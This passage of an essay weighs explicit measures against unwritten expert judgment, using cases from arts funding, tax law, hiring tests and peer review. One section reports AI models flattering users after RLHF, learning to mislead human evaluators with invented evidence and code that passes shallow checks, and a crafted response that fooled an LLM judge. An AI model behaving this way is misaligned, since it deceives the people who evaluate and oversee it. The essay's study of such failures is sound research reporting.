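Nguyen explains how this can happen to experts even if nobody is trying to cheat. The public asks experts to justify what they do, but many of their real reasons make sense only to people with the same training. Experts therefore come under pressure to give other reasons, which changes what they say or do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 2002 that transparency encourages people to hide their real reasons. Nguyen thinks the worse danger is that experts stop acting on those reasons.

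His example is the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government's arts funding agency. Early in its history, members of Congress suspected it of favoritism and complained that the plays it funded had sold few tickets. Its staff could have answered that a play was daring or brilliant, but Congress had no way to tell a sincere artistic judgment from an excuse for funding friends. Applied to an agency in this position, Nguyen's four levels of distortion look like this:

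| Level | How the expert chooses plays |
| --- | --- |
| Deception | On artistic merit, with an invented commercial reason for the record |
| Limitation | On artistic merit, but only from plays that will sell enough tickets |
| Incentivized guidance | By trading merit against ticket sales, because sales now bring the agency money |
| Internalized guidance | By ticket sales, which the expert now regards as the point of the job |

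Deception works only if overseers can't check. Ticket sales are public, so the agency had to turn to a response further down the table. Nguyen also distinguishes overseers who check results from those who want a reason for each decision. The second kind intrudes more, because an expert who must hit a visible target can still choose how to reach it.

A second case comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. Suppose one country has 1,000 traffickers and convicts 100 of them, while another reduces poverty until only 300 traffickers remain and convicts 60. The second country has less trafficking and convicts a larger share of its traffickers, but it reports fewer convictions.

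These cases show that officials and donors often pick bad measures, but they don't show that every public measure would be as bad. Nguyen describes how Charity Navigator, which rates charities, long judged them mainly by how little they spent on running themselves, which pushed them to employ too few people. He says that the best charity is the one that does the most good, and that this is much harder to assess. But other evaluators do try. GiveWell publishes long calculations of how much good a donation does, which outsiders can read and dispute.

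He also accepts that experts sometimes lack the knowledge that matters. The developers of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, had to choose between different ideas of fairness, which being good at machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to do. Similarly, a doctor knows what a treatment will do but not how much a patient minds the side effects. The case for leaving experts alone is strongest where the same experts understand both the method and the goal.

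Nguyen's preferred compromise is for experts to check each other. For example, a philosophy department could have philosophers from another university grade a sample of its students' essays. This wouldn't satisfy a legislator who suspects that all philosophy is worthless, and outsiders have less reason to trust the checkers the more they have in common with the people they check.

### Why distrusted experts adopted rules

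In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that experts who could have relied on their judgment usually began to calculate by fixed rules because they were too weak to resist pressure to do so.

In 1853 a committee of the British Parliament wanted a uniform way to tell sound life insurance companies from unsound ones. The leading actuaries told it that no fixed rule would work and that the task required skill and good character, and they had enough standing to say so. As Porter says in Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, there is "power in having the authority to deviate from the rules", and accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to use it.

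His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbors. According to the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early 20th century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority, so it had little need for standard methods. Nguyen adds that members of Congress kept accusing it of choosing projects to reward particular places. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood control project to exceed its costs. By about 1940, railroads and electricity companies, which stood to lose business to new waterways and dams, were attacking the Corps's figures. The engineers responded with increasingly uniform rules for calculating costs and benefits, which gave the public some evidence that they were choosing projects fairly.

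A rule protects outsiders because it lets them challenge a single decision. If a grant program awards points under a published scheme and an applicant with 80 points loses to one with 60, the loser can prove that something went wrong. If officials decide by unwritten judgment, they can give a plausible reason for each rejection, and only a pattern across many cases will reveal favoritism. If they accept 60% of their friends and 50% of equally good strangers, an investigator needs records of nearly 400 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

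The Corps's rules did not remove politics from its work. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the Corps had to keep its reputation for impartiality while respecting the customs of Congress. Officials could also manipulate the numbers. In 2000 Donald Sweeney, an economist at the Corps, revealed that his superiors had altered a study of new locks on the upper Mississippi after he found that the locks weren't yet worth building. Army investigators confirmed the manipulation. The written method didn't prevent it, but Sweeney could point to a specific change. He would have had much less to show if the Corps had just announced that in its experience the locks were needed.

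Porter's history explains why rules spread, but not whether they improved decisions. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) describes standard calculation as suited to the constrained political situations that created the demand for it. The Army Corps of Engineers may have built worse dams by ignoring whatever it couldn't price, while treating the districts competing for them more fairly.

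### Whose baskets measured the grain

Critics of Scott object that local, unwritten arrangements also benefit some people at the expense of others. The anthropologist Tania Murray Li, in a 2005 article, questions his separation of a powerful state from the practical knowledge of the people it governs. Village landlords and moneylenders know the local customs at least as well as anyone and often set them.

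Some of the best evidence for this objection is in Scott's own book. Before the French Revolution, many peasants paid rent in baskets of grain, and the size of a basket varied from place to place. A lord could collect more grain by using a larger basket, heaping the grain above the rim or having it poured from shoulder height so that it packed down. Scott cites an estimate that the basket used to collect the main feudal rent grew by about a third between 1674 and 1716. A family that owed 12 baskets in 1716 would hand over about as much grain as 16 baskets had held in 1674, although its official rent had not changed.

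In 1789, petitioners from all over France asked the king for uniform weights and measures. They wanted this kind of simplification, which Scott associates with the state, because it would protect them from local lords, but it also made them easier to tax.

Some people usually know more about unwritten criteria than others do. The lord, for example, knew how he would fill the basket. A student whose parents went to a university knows more about what its professors admire than one whose parents didn't. Secret exam questions, if they stay secret, are equally unknown to both students, but unwritten expectations give the first one an advantage.

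### Why an incomplete measure doesn't prove the case for judgment

Arguments about legibility often claim both that explicit measures omit something valuable and that leaving the criteria unwritten preserves it. The forests and the law schools are good evidence for the first claim, but the second needs separate evidence, because unwritten judgment can miss the same thing and introduce other errors.

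A little arithmetic makes the difference clear. Suppose that a candidate's true worth is *A* + *B*, where anyone can count *A* but only an expert can recognize *B*. A published score reports *A* alone, so its typical error is the spread (standard deviation) of *B*, say 10 points. An expert's verdict includes *A* and some fraction *c* of *B*. It also includes favoritism, with a spread of *F*, and plain inconsistency, with a spread of *N*. If these are independent of each other and of *B*, and average out to zero, the typical error of the verdict is

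√[(1 − *c*)² × 10² + *F*² + *N*²].

| Method | Share of *B* recognized | Favoritism | Inconsistency | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published score | None | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Expert | Half | 6 | 7 | 10.5 |
| More perceptive expert | Four-fifths | 6 | 7 | 9.4 |
| Impartial expert | Half | 0 | 7 | 8.6 |

The published score omits something real in every comparison, and all three experts can see at least half of it, but the first expert is still slightly less accurate than the score. Gaming can reverse that result. If candidates differ in how much they inflate *A*, and this adds an independent error of 5 points to the published score, the score's typical error rises to 11.2. The reversal assumes that the same inflation doesn't fool the expert and that candidates don't put their effort into befriending the expert instead.

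We can't learn how much the experts recognize, or how consistently they judge, by showing that a measure is crude. Someone has to test both, which is possible in some fields and very difficult in others.

Abolishing a measure may also fail to restore the judgment it replaced, just as destroying the foresters' tables would not have turned rows of spruce back into a mixed forest. An administrator who has pursued a ranking for ten years may have little practice in deciding what else makes a good law school, and younger colleagues may never have had any.

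An institution can sometimes keep both explicit measures and expert judgment. A hospital could require staff to treat any baby that meets the criteria on a checklist, and also let the pediatrician order treatment for a baby that doesn't. The checklist then protects families from a careless doctor without stopping a good one from using her judgment. Some babies will be treated unnecessarily, because either the checklist or the pediatrician can now trigger treatment. This approach works less well for prizes, jobs and grants, where the number of places is fixed and every exception an expert makes for one candidate takes a place from another.

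## Holistic and unwritten expert judgment

The pediatrician's glance is a *holistic judgment*, an overall assessment made without fixed weights for its parts. Such judgments resist some kinds of gaming because the judge decides after seeing what people have done, and so only has to recognize tricks that whoever wrote a rule would have had to anticipate.

Tax law has a famous example. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another business. If her company had given her the shares, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. Instead she created a new company, moved the shares into it under a law that exempted corporate reorganizations from tax, closed it after six days and took the shares out. She then sold them and reported only a capital gain, which the law taxed less heavily. Legislators had not thought to ban such short-lived companies, and every step followed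 the wording of the law. In 1935 the US Supreme Court ruled against her anyway, because the new company had no business purpose except moving the shares.

### Rules, standards and tax shelters

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide in advance what a rule requires, while a court decides what a standard requires after someone has acted. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, both for courts and for people who want to know what they may do.

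Rules suit situations that come up often. If a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs nothing to write and 5 per case to apply, the rule is cheaper once there are more than 250 cases.

The law professor David Weisbach explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why avoidance weakens this case for relying almost entirely on rules in tax law, even though millions of people file returns every year. A simple rule might tax 999 transactions in 1,000 correctly and let one odd type escape. In most areas of law that would be an excellent rule. But taxpayers can choose the form of their transactions, so the odd type stops being rare once advisers notice it. Lawmakers then add a rule against it, which has gaps of its own. Weisbach argued that a general standard against avoidance lets the other rules stay simple, because courts can use it to deal with odd cases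 that nobody listed.

A standard deters avoidance only if losing in court is expensive. In 2010 Congress wrote one of the courts' standards, the "economic substance" doctrine, into the tax code. It added a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer had not disclosed the transaction. Suppose that an undisclosed scheme saves $1 million and has a probability *p* of failing, after allowing for the chance that nobody examines it. Before interest and advisers' fees, its expected value in millions is

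(1 − *p*) − 0.4*p* = 1 − 1.4*p*,

so it is worth trying unless the chance of failure is above 71%. With no penalty, it would be worth trying however likely it was to fail.

Courts also apply standards unevenly. The anti-abuse tests in American tax law have traditionally required judges to weigh the facts of the taxpayer's case and ignore the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, and Choi writes in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law* that this creates inconsistency and confusion. Judges also have to publish their reasons, so each ruling gives advisers a better idea of what the next court will accept.

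Computers may strengthen the case for standards. Some governments and researchers want to write tax law in a form that a program can run. A program that can calculate the tax on any transaction can also search for transactions with unexpectedly low tax. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, warns that this could make abusive shelters easier to develop and defend, even for people who know little about tax, and that the law might have to change how it deals with such shelters.

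### Clinicians against formulas

An expert who can spot gaming may still judge everything else less accurately than a formula. Psychologists have compared experts with statistical formulas since the 1950s, usually by giving both similar information about the same people and checking which predictions were more accurate.

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 comparisons of experts' predictions with those of formulas, drawn from studies of human health and behavior. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, the experts did substantially better in 6–16%, and the two were about equal in the rest. The formulas were more accurate even when the experts were experienced, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

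People seem to be good at gathering information but less good at combining it. A clinician may notice an important symptom that no form covers, then give it too much weight in one case and too little in the next, whereas a formula would give it the same weight every time.

Most of these comparisons involved little gaming, because researchers typically calculated a formula's predictions from existing records and the patients had no formula to game. The results are strong evidence that formulas combine honest data better than experts do, but they don't measure how much accuracy a formula loses once people know it decides who gets parole or a hospital bed.

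### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Job applicants do have a reason to look better than they are. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, their personality and how they would handle work situations. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they liked.

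The median worker left the job after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers compare similar workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer.

They then compared how often 445 managers overruled the test. Suppose that ten green and five yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. Hiring that yellow ahead of the eight remaining greens counts as eight exceptions. The manager could have made at most 30 exceptions, by hiring three yellows ahead of all ten greens, so the exception rate is 8 out of 30, or 27%. The average rate was 22%.

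Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires, when they should have made better ones if they were acting on something the test had missed. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. At the six firms with suitable records, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these workers made up for leaving sooner by producing more per hour.

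The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green applicants turned the job down. To check this, the researchers limited the analysis to applicant pools with at least as many greens as jobs, and the result held. They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month. Greens in this group stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

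Applicants probably gamed the test to some extent, since anyone taking a personality questionnaire to get a job can guess that employers like reliable people, but Hoffman and colleagues didn't measure this. The test still predicted who would stay, perhaps partly because its makers chose and weighted the questions by how earlier applicants' answers had matched their later performance, so answers that everyone faked would have counted for little. The formula that outperformed the managers was also partly hidden, because applicants could see the questions but not the proprietary scoring algorithm. The study doesn't show how the managers would have done against a published formula that applicants had spent months practicing for.

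### What people vote for

Unwritten criteria can be quite stable. If a judge always prefers longer answers, the score is roughly

*score* = *quality* + *b* × *length* + *noise*,

where *b* is the strength of the preference and *noise* is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. The judge may not know that *b* exists, but a company or a training process can pick it up from the scores.

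Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote without written criteria. In 2024 three of the site's researchers, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, measured what the votes rewarded besides quality. Their post *Does style matter?* adds four features to the formula that turns votes into scores: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The formula then estimates together how good each model is and how much each feature helps an answer win votes.

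Length mattered most. When two models are equally good, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time. Headings, lists and bold type each add less than one percentage point once the formula accounts for length. After the correction, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

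This correction can remove too much, because a longer answer is sometimes longer for a good reason. It also covers only the features that someone thought to include. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis. It came second on the leaderboard, and fifth after the correction for length and formatting. The version that Meta released came 32nd. The two versions may have differed in quality too, but the correction left most of the experimental version's advantage in place.

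### Flattery and convincing mistakes

Voters' tastes do more damage when a company trains a model on them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them. In a set of human judgments that companies had used for training, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained to imitate them sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a mistake over one that corrected it.

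OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says the new reward weakened another that had been limiting flattery.

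Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the release that the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for flattery, and it went ahead because the model's measured results were good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The testers noticed a fault that nobody had written a criterion for, but users' ratings, another kind of unwritten judgment, had helped cause that fault. This is only one case, and OpenAI hasn't said how often such warnings are false alarms.

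Training on approval can also make mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with three to ten minutes for each answer. The training made people accept wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming tasks, but did not make the model more accurate at either. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people were likely to run.

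### An hour with each piece of work

Professionals with more time may be harder to mislead. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark built from professionals' work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs, in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, and they spend more than an hour on the average comparison.

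In the fall of 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human in 47.6% of comparisons. It did best on appearance, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. The graders could sometimes guess which company's model had produced the work, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Two graders who compared the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Random choices would agree about half the time. If every comparison had a right answer and all graders were equally reliable, 71% agreement would mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time, if their mistakes were independent. Adding graders doesn't correct a mistake they all make, such as being swayed by an attractive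 layout.

The graders also explained their choices, and OpenAI sorted the explanations to see why models lost. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. OpenAI then wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work for errors and look at each page as an image before submitting it. With this prompt, the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of its slide presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

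Most of this was real improvement, because readers don't want black squares in a report. But it also shows how quickly developers can learn an unwritten standard once judges give reasons. A less scrupulous developer could use the same explanations to learn which faults professionals overlook.

### When an AI model is the judge

For each model, OpenAI had three graders compare each of three attempts at its 220 public tasks, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. Each comparison took over an hour, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, though they still recommend human experts.

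Later projects rely more heavily on AI judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to grade GDPval tasks and checked its grades against those of two other small models and some human experts.

| Who judged the same work | How often they agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Two professionals | 71% |
| A professional and OpenAI's automatic grader | 66% |
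| Human experts and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% (23 of 32 comparisons) |
| Two of the three small AI models | 72–77% |

The first two figures treat ties differently from the others, so small differences between the rows mean little. With only 32 comparisons, the true figure for Gemini could be from about 55% to 84%. AI judges may also agree with each other because they share tastes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

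Model graders have some known biases. OpenAI's grader agreed less with human experts when it judged outputs from capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favor their own writing. Graders may also favor whichever answer comes first, so careful evaluators vary the order.

Holistic judgments can also favor length. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Dubois and colleagues found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) that one model's win rate was 23% when it was told to be brief and 64% when it was told to be wordy. A statistical correction for length narrowed this range to 42–52%.

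Later that year, Zheng, Pang and colleagues beat the corrected version with a single response that ignored the question and was submitted for every prompt. A human judge would have rejected it at once, but it won 86.5% of the time on the corrected measure, as they report in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. The response imitated the format of the LLM judge's instructions, and an automated search had made it more effective. The researchers prepared it without using the benchmark's questions, so keeping those secret would not have stopped them.

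That judge was a version of GPT-4, and the same trick may not work on current models. Some evaluators also now use more than one judge. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models on the public GDPval tasks through blind comparisons, and systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that a rotating panel of three AI judges replaced a single one in June 2026. A developer now has to score well with several judges, which is harder if they reward different qualities.

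In the current ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. As with Arena's votes, more comparisons would reduce random error but not the effect of a preference the whole panel shares.

One way to look for bias in AI graders is to replace them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI graders for its broader Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. This suggests that quirks specific to the old graders had little effect on the results. But the comparison can't reveal a bias that the old and new graders share. Only people checking the work or its consequences could find that.

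### When unwritten judgment works best

Unwritten judgment resists gaming longest when people can consult the judge only a few times. If a judge picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, it takes a little over 500 votes to detect the preference reliably, and about 20,000 if the rate is 51%. A job applicant who meets a hiring panel once learns almost nothing about its habits, while a company that trains on the panel's verdicts will eventually find even its weak preferences. Kaplow's argument about cost supports the same conclusion, since standards cost least when cases are rare.

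Judges also need different blind spots. An engineer and an accountant reading the same proposal will probably miss different things, so it is hard to fool both with one trick. Three copies of the same AI model, or three people trained in the same office, offer much less protection.

Judges have the advantage of seeing a trick after someone has tried it, but they need time to look for it. Wen and colleagues gave their judges at most ten minutes, and models got more wrong answers past them after training. The GDPval graders took over an hour. That is enough time to open a spreadsheet and check the sums, but nobody has shown that it is enough against a model trained to please those graders.

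Finally, judges need to find out whether they were right. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study had plenty of practice, making about 200 hires each, but they generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues point to more skilled settings where judgment does add something. For example, scientists' reviews of grant proposals contain useful information that the applicants' CVs don't. The Gujarat inspectors, who chose plants to visit far better than a random draw did, could use years of their own pollution readings.

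However, managers usually get feedback only on the people they hired and don't learn how the rejected applicants would have done. Hoffman and colleagues could partly fill this gap only because some firms later hired people they had first passed over. An evaluator can do the same on purpose by accepting a few borderline candidates at random and recording the results.

A firm that wants a hiring test's consistency but also wants managers to catch applicants who game it can let managers overrule the test but limit how often they do so. The economist Alex Frankel has worked out conditions under which such a cap is the firm's best policy. A manager who may make only one exception in ten hires has to save it for the applicant they are surest about. The right cap depends on how much gaming there is. When few applicants fake their answers, most exceptions are probably mistakes, but managers will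 need to make more exceptions once coaching companies start selling the answers to the test.

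## How to tell protection from arbitrariness

Evaluators can say that people would game the criteria if they knew them, whether they are protecting a good measurement or hiding arbitrary decisions. Outsiders can still check the decisions with the tests in the table. None of these tests requires the evaluator to reveal a criterion, so fear of gaming is a poor reason to refuse them.

| Test | What a bad result suggests | What the test can miss |
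| --- | --- | --- |
| Have independent judges score the same work twice | The result depends on who happened to judge | A bias that all the judges share |
| Compare scores with later outcomes | The score doesn't follow the target | How the people turned away would have done |
| Compare wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, overall and by group | Carelessness or favoritism | Mistakes that nobody has a way to recognize |
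| Check whether honest effort raises the score | The evaluation rewards something else | Tricks that raise the score even more |

Most of these tests require the evaluator's records or cooperation. Outsiders can occasionally run one without either, as when researchers entered the same model in Chatbot Arena twice.

### Scoring the same work twice

Suppose that two panels independently judge the same 200 submissions, and that each accepts 50 of them.

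| | Panel B accepts | Panel B rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel A accepts | 25 | 25 |
| Panel A rejects | 25 | 125 |

The panels agree on 150 of the 200, or 75%, which sounds respectable. But half of what either panel accepts, the other rejects. Most of the agreement is about rejections, and two panels that each accept a random quarter of the submissions would already agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

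*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33.

Kappa is 0 for panels that agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 for panels that always agree. These two panels are a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The overall rate of agreement can rise even as the decisions become more random. The next table assumes the two panels' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.55, and varies only the share of submissions they accept.

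| Share accepted | Decisions on which the panels agree | One panel's acceptances that the other shares | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 0.37 |
| 25% | 75% | 51% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 87% | 36% | 0.28 |

A selective organization that wants to look consistent will therefore quote the first figure, while an applicant should ask for the second.

The example with 200 submissions closely resembles a real experiment. In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the program that year and set up the experiment, revisit the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed both reviews, 22 were accepted by both committees, 101 were rejected by both, and 43 got split decisions, which gives a kappa of 0.33. If the conference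 had used the other committee, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. Because the sample had so few accepted papers, the true share could be between about 38% and a little over 60%.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was about five times as large. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%), compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. Kappa was again about 0.34, and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. The consistency of the process had not noticeably changed as the conference grew.

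Cortes and Lawrence also looked for the source of the disagreement in about 6,000 review scores from 2014. They split each score into three parts:

*score* = *quality that all reviewers see* + *reviewer's general harshness* + *reviewer's personal opinion of this paper*.

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. More reviewers per paper would help, though each additional one helps less.

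An organization can test its own staff in a similar way by giving several of them the same cases without letting them confer. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit in their 2021 book *Noise*. In one audit they describe, underwriters at an insurance company set prices for the same made-up customers. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, as when one quotes $10,000 and the other $17,600. For the staff who valued claims, it was 43%. Executives generally expect around 10%.

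An audit like this can embarrass an honest organization. The underwriters weren't favoring anyone, and the NeurIPS reviewers were mostly trying to do a good job. A low kappa shows that the result depends heavily on luck, whatever the reason. It also weakens the case for secrecy, because an unreliable measurement is less worth protecting from gaming.

### Checking scores against what happened later

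High agreement isn't enough to show that an evaluation works. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would be consistent but wrong. They add that if some mistakes are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because a consistent mistake would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

To test whether the scores meant anything, they counted how often other researchers had cited each paper seven years later. Unusually, they could also do this for many of the rejected papers, because the authors had published them elsewhere or posted them online.

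| Papers submitted in 2014 | Number | Correlation between review score and later citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 414 | 0.05 (standard error 0.05) |
| Rejected, and later found | 680 | 0.22 (standard error 0.04) |

Among the accepted papers, the reviewers' scores barely predicted later influence. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers could identify weak papers but not the best ones.

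Part of this difference arises because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. If the correlation across all submissions were 0.30 and both quantities followed bell curves, it would be about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is still about two standard errors below 0.15, so the reviewers probably were worse at ranking good papers.

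Citations are also an imperfect measure, and they favor fashionable subjects. The reviewers' instructions asked them to judge quality separately from likely impact, so a low correlation doesn't prove that they judged quality badly. An outsider who runs this test should ask the evaluator beforehand which outcome the score is supposed to predict. Otherwise the evaluator can dismiss any disappointing result by saying that the test used the wrong outcome.

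### What the pattern of mistakes suggests

An evaluator may also be consistent and reasonably accurate but make mistakes that suit its own interests. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats government agencies, lenders and employers that use secret algorithms as agents of the public with interests of their own. A better algorithm costs the evaluator money, while much of the benefit goes to the people it judges. Secrecy makes it easier to save that money without anyone noticing. Such an evaluator is unlikely to admit that it wants to avoid scrutiny, so Cofone and Strandburg expect it to exaggerate the danger of gaming.

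They argue that disclosure can cause serious gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The measure is a loose enough stand-in for the target that people can raise one without the other.
2. The secret concerns something people can change. Nobody can change their age or their past convictions.
3. Changing it costs people less than they would gain.
4. The change doesn't make them any more deserving.

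The first condition connects gaming with accuracy. Suppose a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, it will make few mistakes, and hardly anyone will volunteer for 2,600 hours just to fool it. If it accepts a single ten-hour stint, applicants can easily game the rule, but the rule would be a poor guide even if nobody gamed it, because people volunteer for a day for all sorts of reasons.

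Cofone and Strandburg find the argument that secrecy prevents gaming most believable for measures of middling quality. They reject the idea that the worst measures need secrecy most, because a very bad measure excludes so many deserving people that someone who learns how to pass it may well be correcting a mistake. Even for middling measures, they want the evaluator to explain why disclosure would help cheats more than people who were misjudged.

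The two kinds of mistake also help show whether the evaluator is sincere. Suppose an agency gives benefits to many people who don't qualify and rarely turns away anyone who does. If it says it must keep its criteria secret to stop undeserving people from getting benefits, its explanation doesn't fit its behavior. The opposite pattern, with few wrong awards and many wrong refusals, makes its concern about gaming more believable. But the agency may also be careless about refusals because each one saves it money.

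Averages can hide large differences between groups. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of an algorithm that is correct for 90% of people overall, but for 97% of one group and 65% of another. This is possible if the second group makes up about 22% of the population. If a small group gets worse decisions, its members may have too little influence to get the problem fixed.

Cofone and Strandburg want evaluators to publish their false positive and false negative rates for each group, along with how often each group gets a favorable decision. Nobody can use these figures to game the evaluation. If the figures look suspicious, they want the law to presume that something is wrong and require the evaluator to justify the pattern. An evaluator that can't do so would have to disclose more, perhaps only to a regulator at first. An evaluator that has never measured its mistakes would also come under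 suspicion.

The presumption has to be open to rebuttal, because a fair score can produce unequal error rates. Suppose a program rates defendants in two groups of 1,000 people each, and in both groups 60% of those it rates as high risk commit another crime, as do 20% of those it rates as low risk. It rates 500 people as high risk in the first group and 200 in the second. Of the people who don't reoffend, the program will have wrongly rated 33% as high risk in the first group (200 of 600) but only 11% in the second (80 of 720). A rating corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups, yet people who don't reoffend are three times as likely to be rated high risk if they are in the first. COMPAS, whose developers had to choose between ideas of fairness, caused an argument of this kind.

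Cofone and Strandburg's claim that accurate measures are hard to game has a larger exception than they allow. They give the example of a gang's secret meeting place, where being seen is excellent evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves. They consider such cases rare, but held-out test questions work the same way. A private benchmark can measure a skill very accurately and become useless soon after its owner publishes the answers. A secret test's low error rate therefore doesn't show that the test would stay accurate if published.

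### How often officials have seen gaming

*Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) draws on interviews with 27 people who worked on machine learning systems for police forces, tax agencies and other public bodies in five countries. Several worried about gaming, and one tax agency was willing to name the kinds of business it was looking at but not the weights in its model. Most of these worries were precautions and didn't come from experience with a working system. This lack of experience is weak evidence that gaming is rare, since the secrecy may have prevented it.

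The agencies were also concerned about their own staff. One tax agency told its auditors what a model was designed to predict, but not which facts had led it to flag a particular business, in case the auditors based their investigation on those facts.

Other public bodies publish their criteria in full. The British and Dutch prison systems have released the weights in models that predict whether an offender will reoffend. To the extent that these models rely on past convictions, prisoners can't act on the information, so the second of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions fails.

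### A Dutch fraud detector

The Dutch government argued in court that disclosing the criteria of its SyRI system would let people game them. SyRI combined records from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labor fraud. The law let it use 17 categories of data, including data on work, housing, taxes and property. SyRI gave points for each warning sign, with more for improbable ones, and flagged anyone above a cut-off. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued to stop it.

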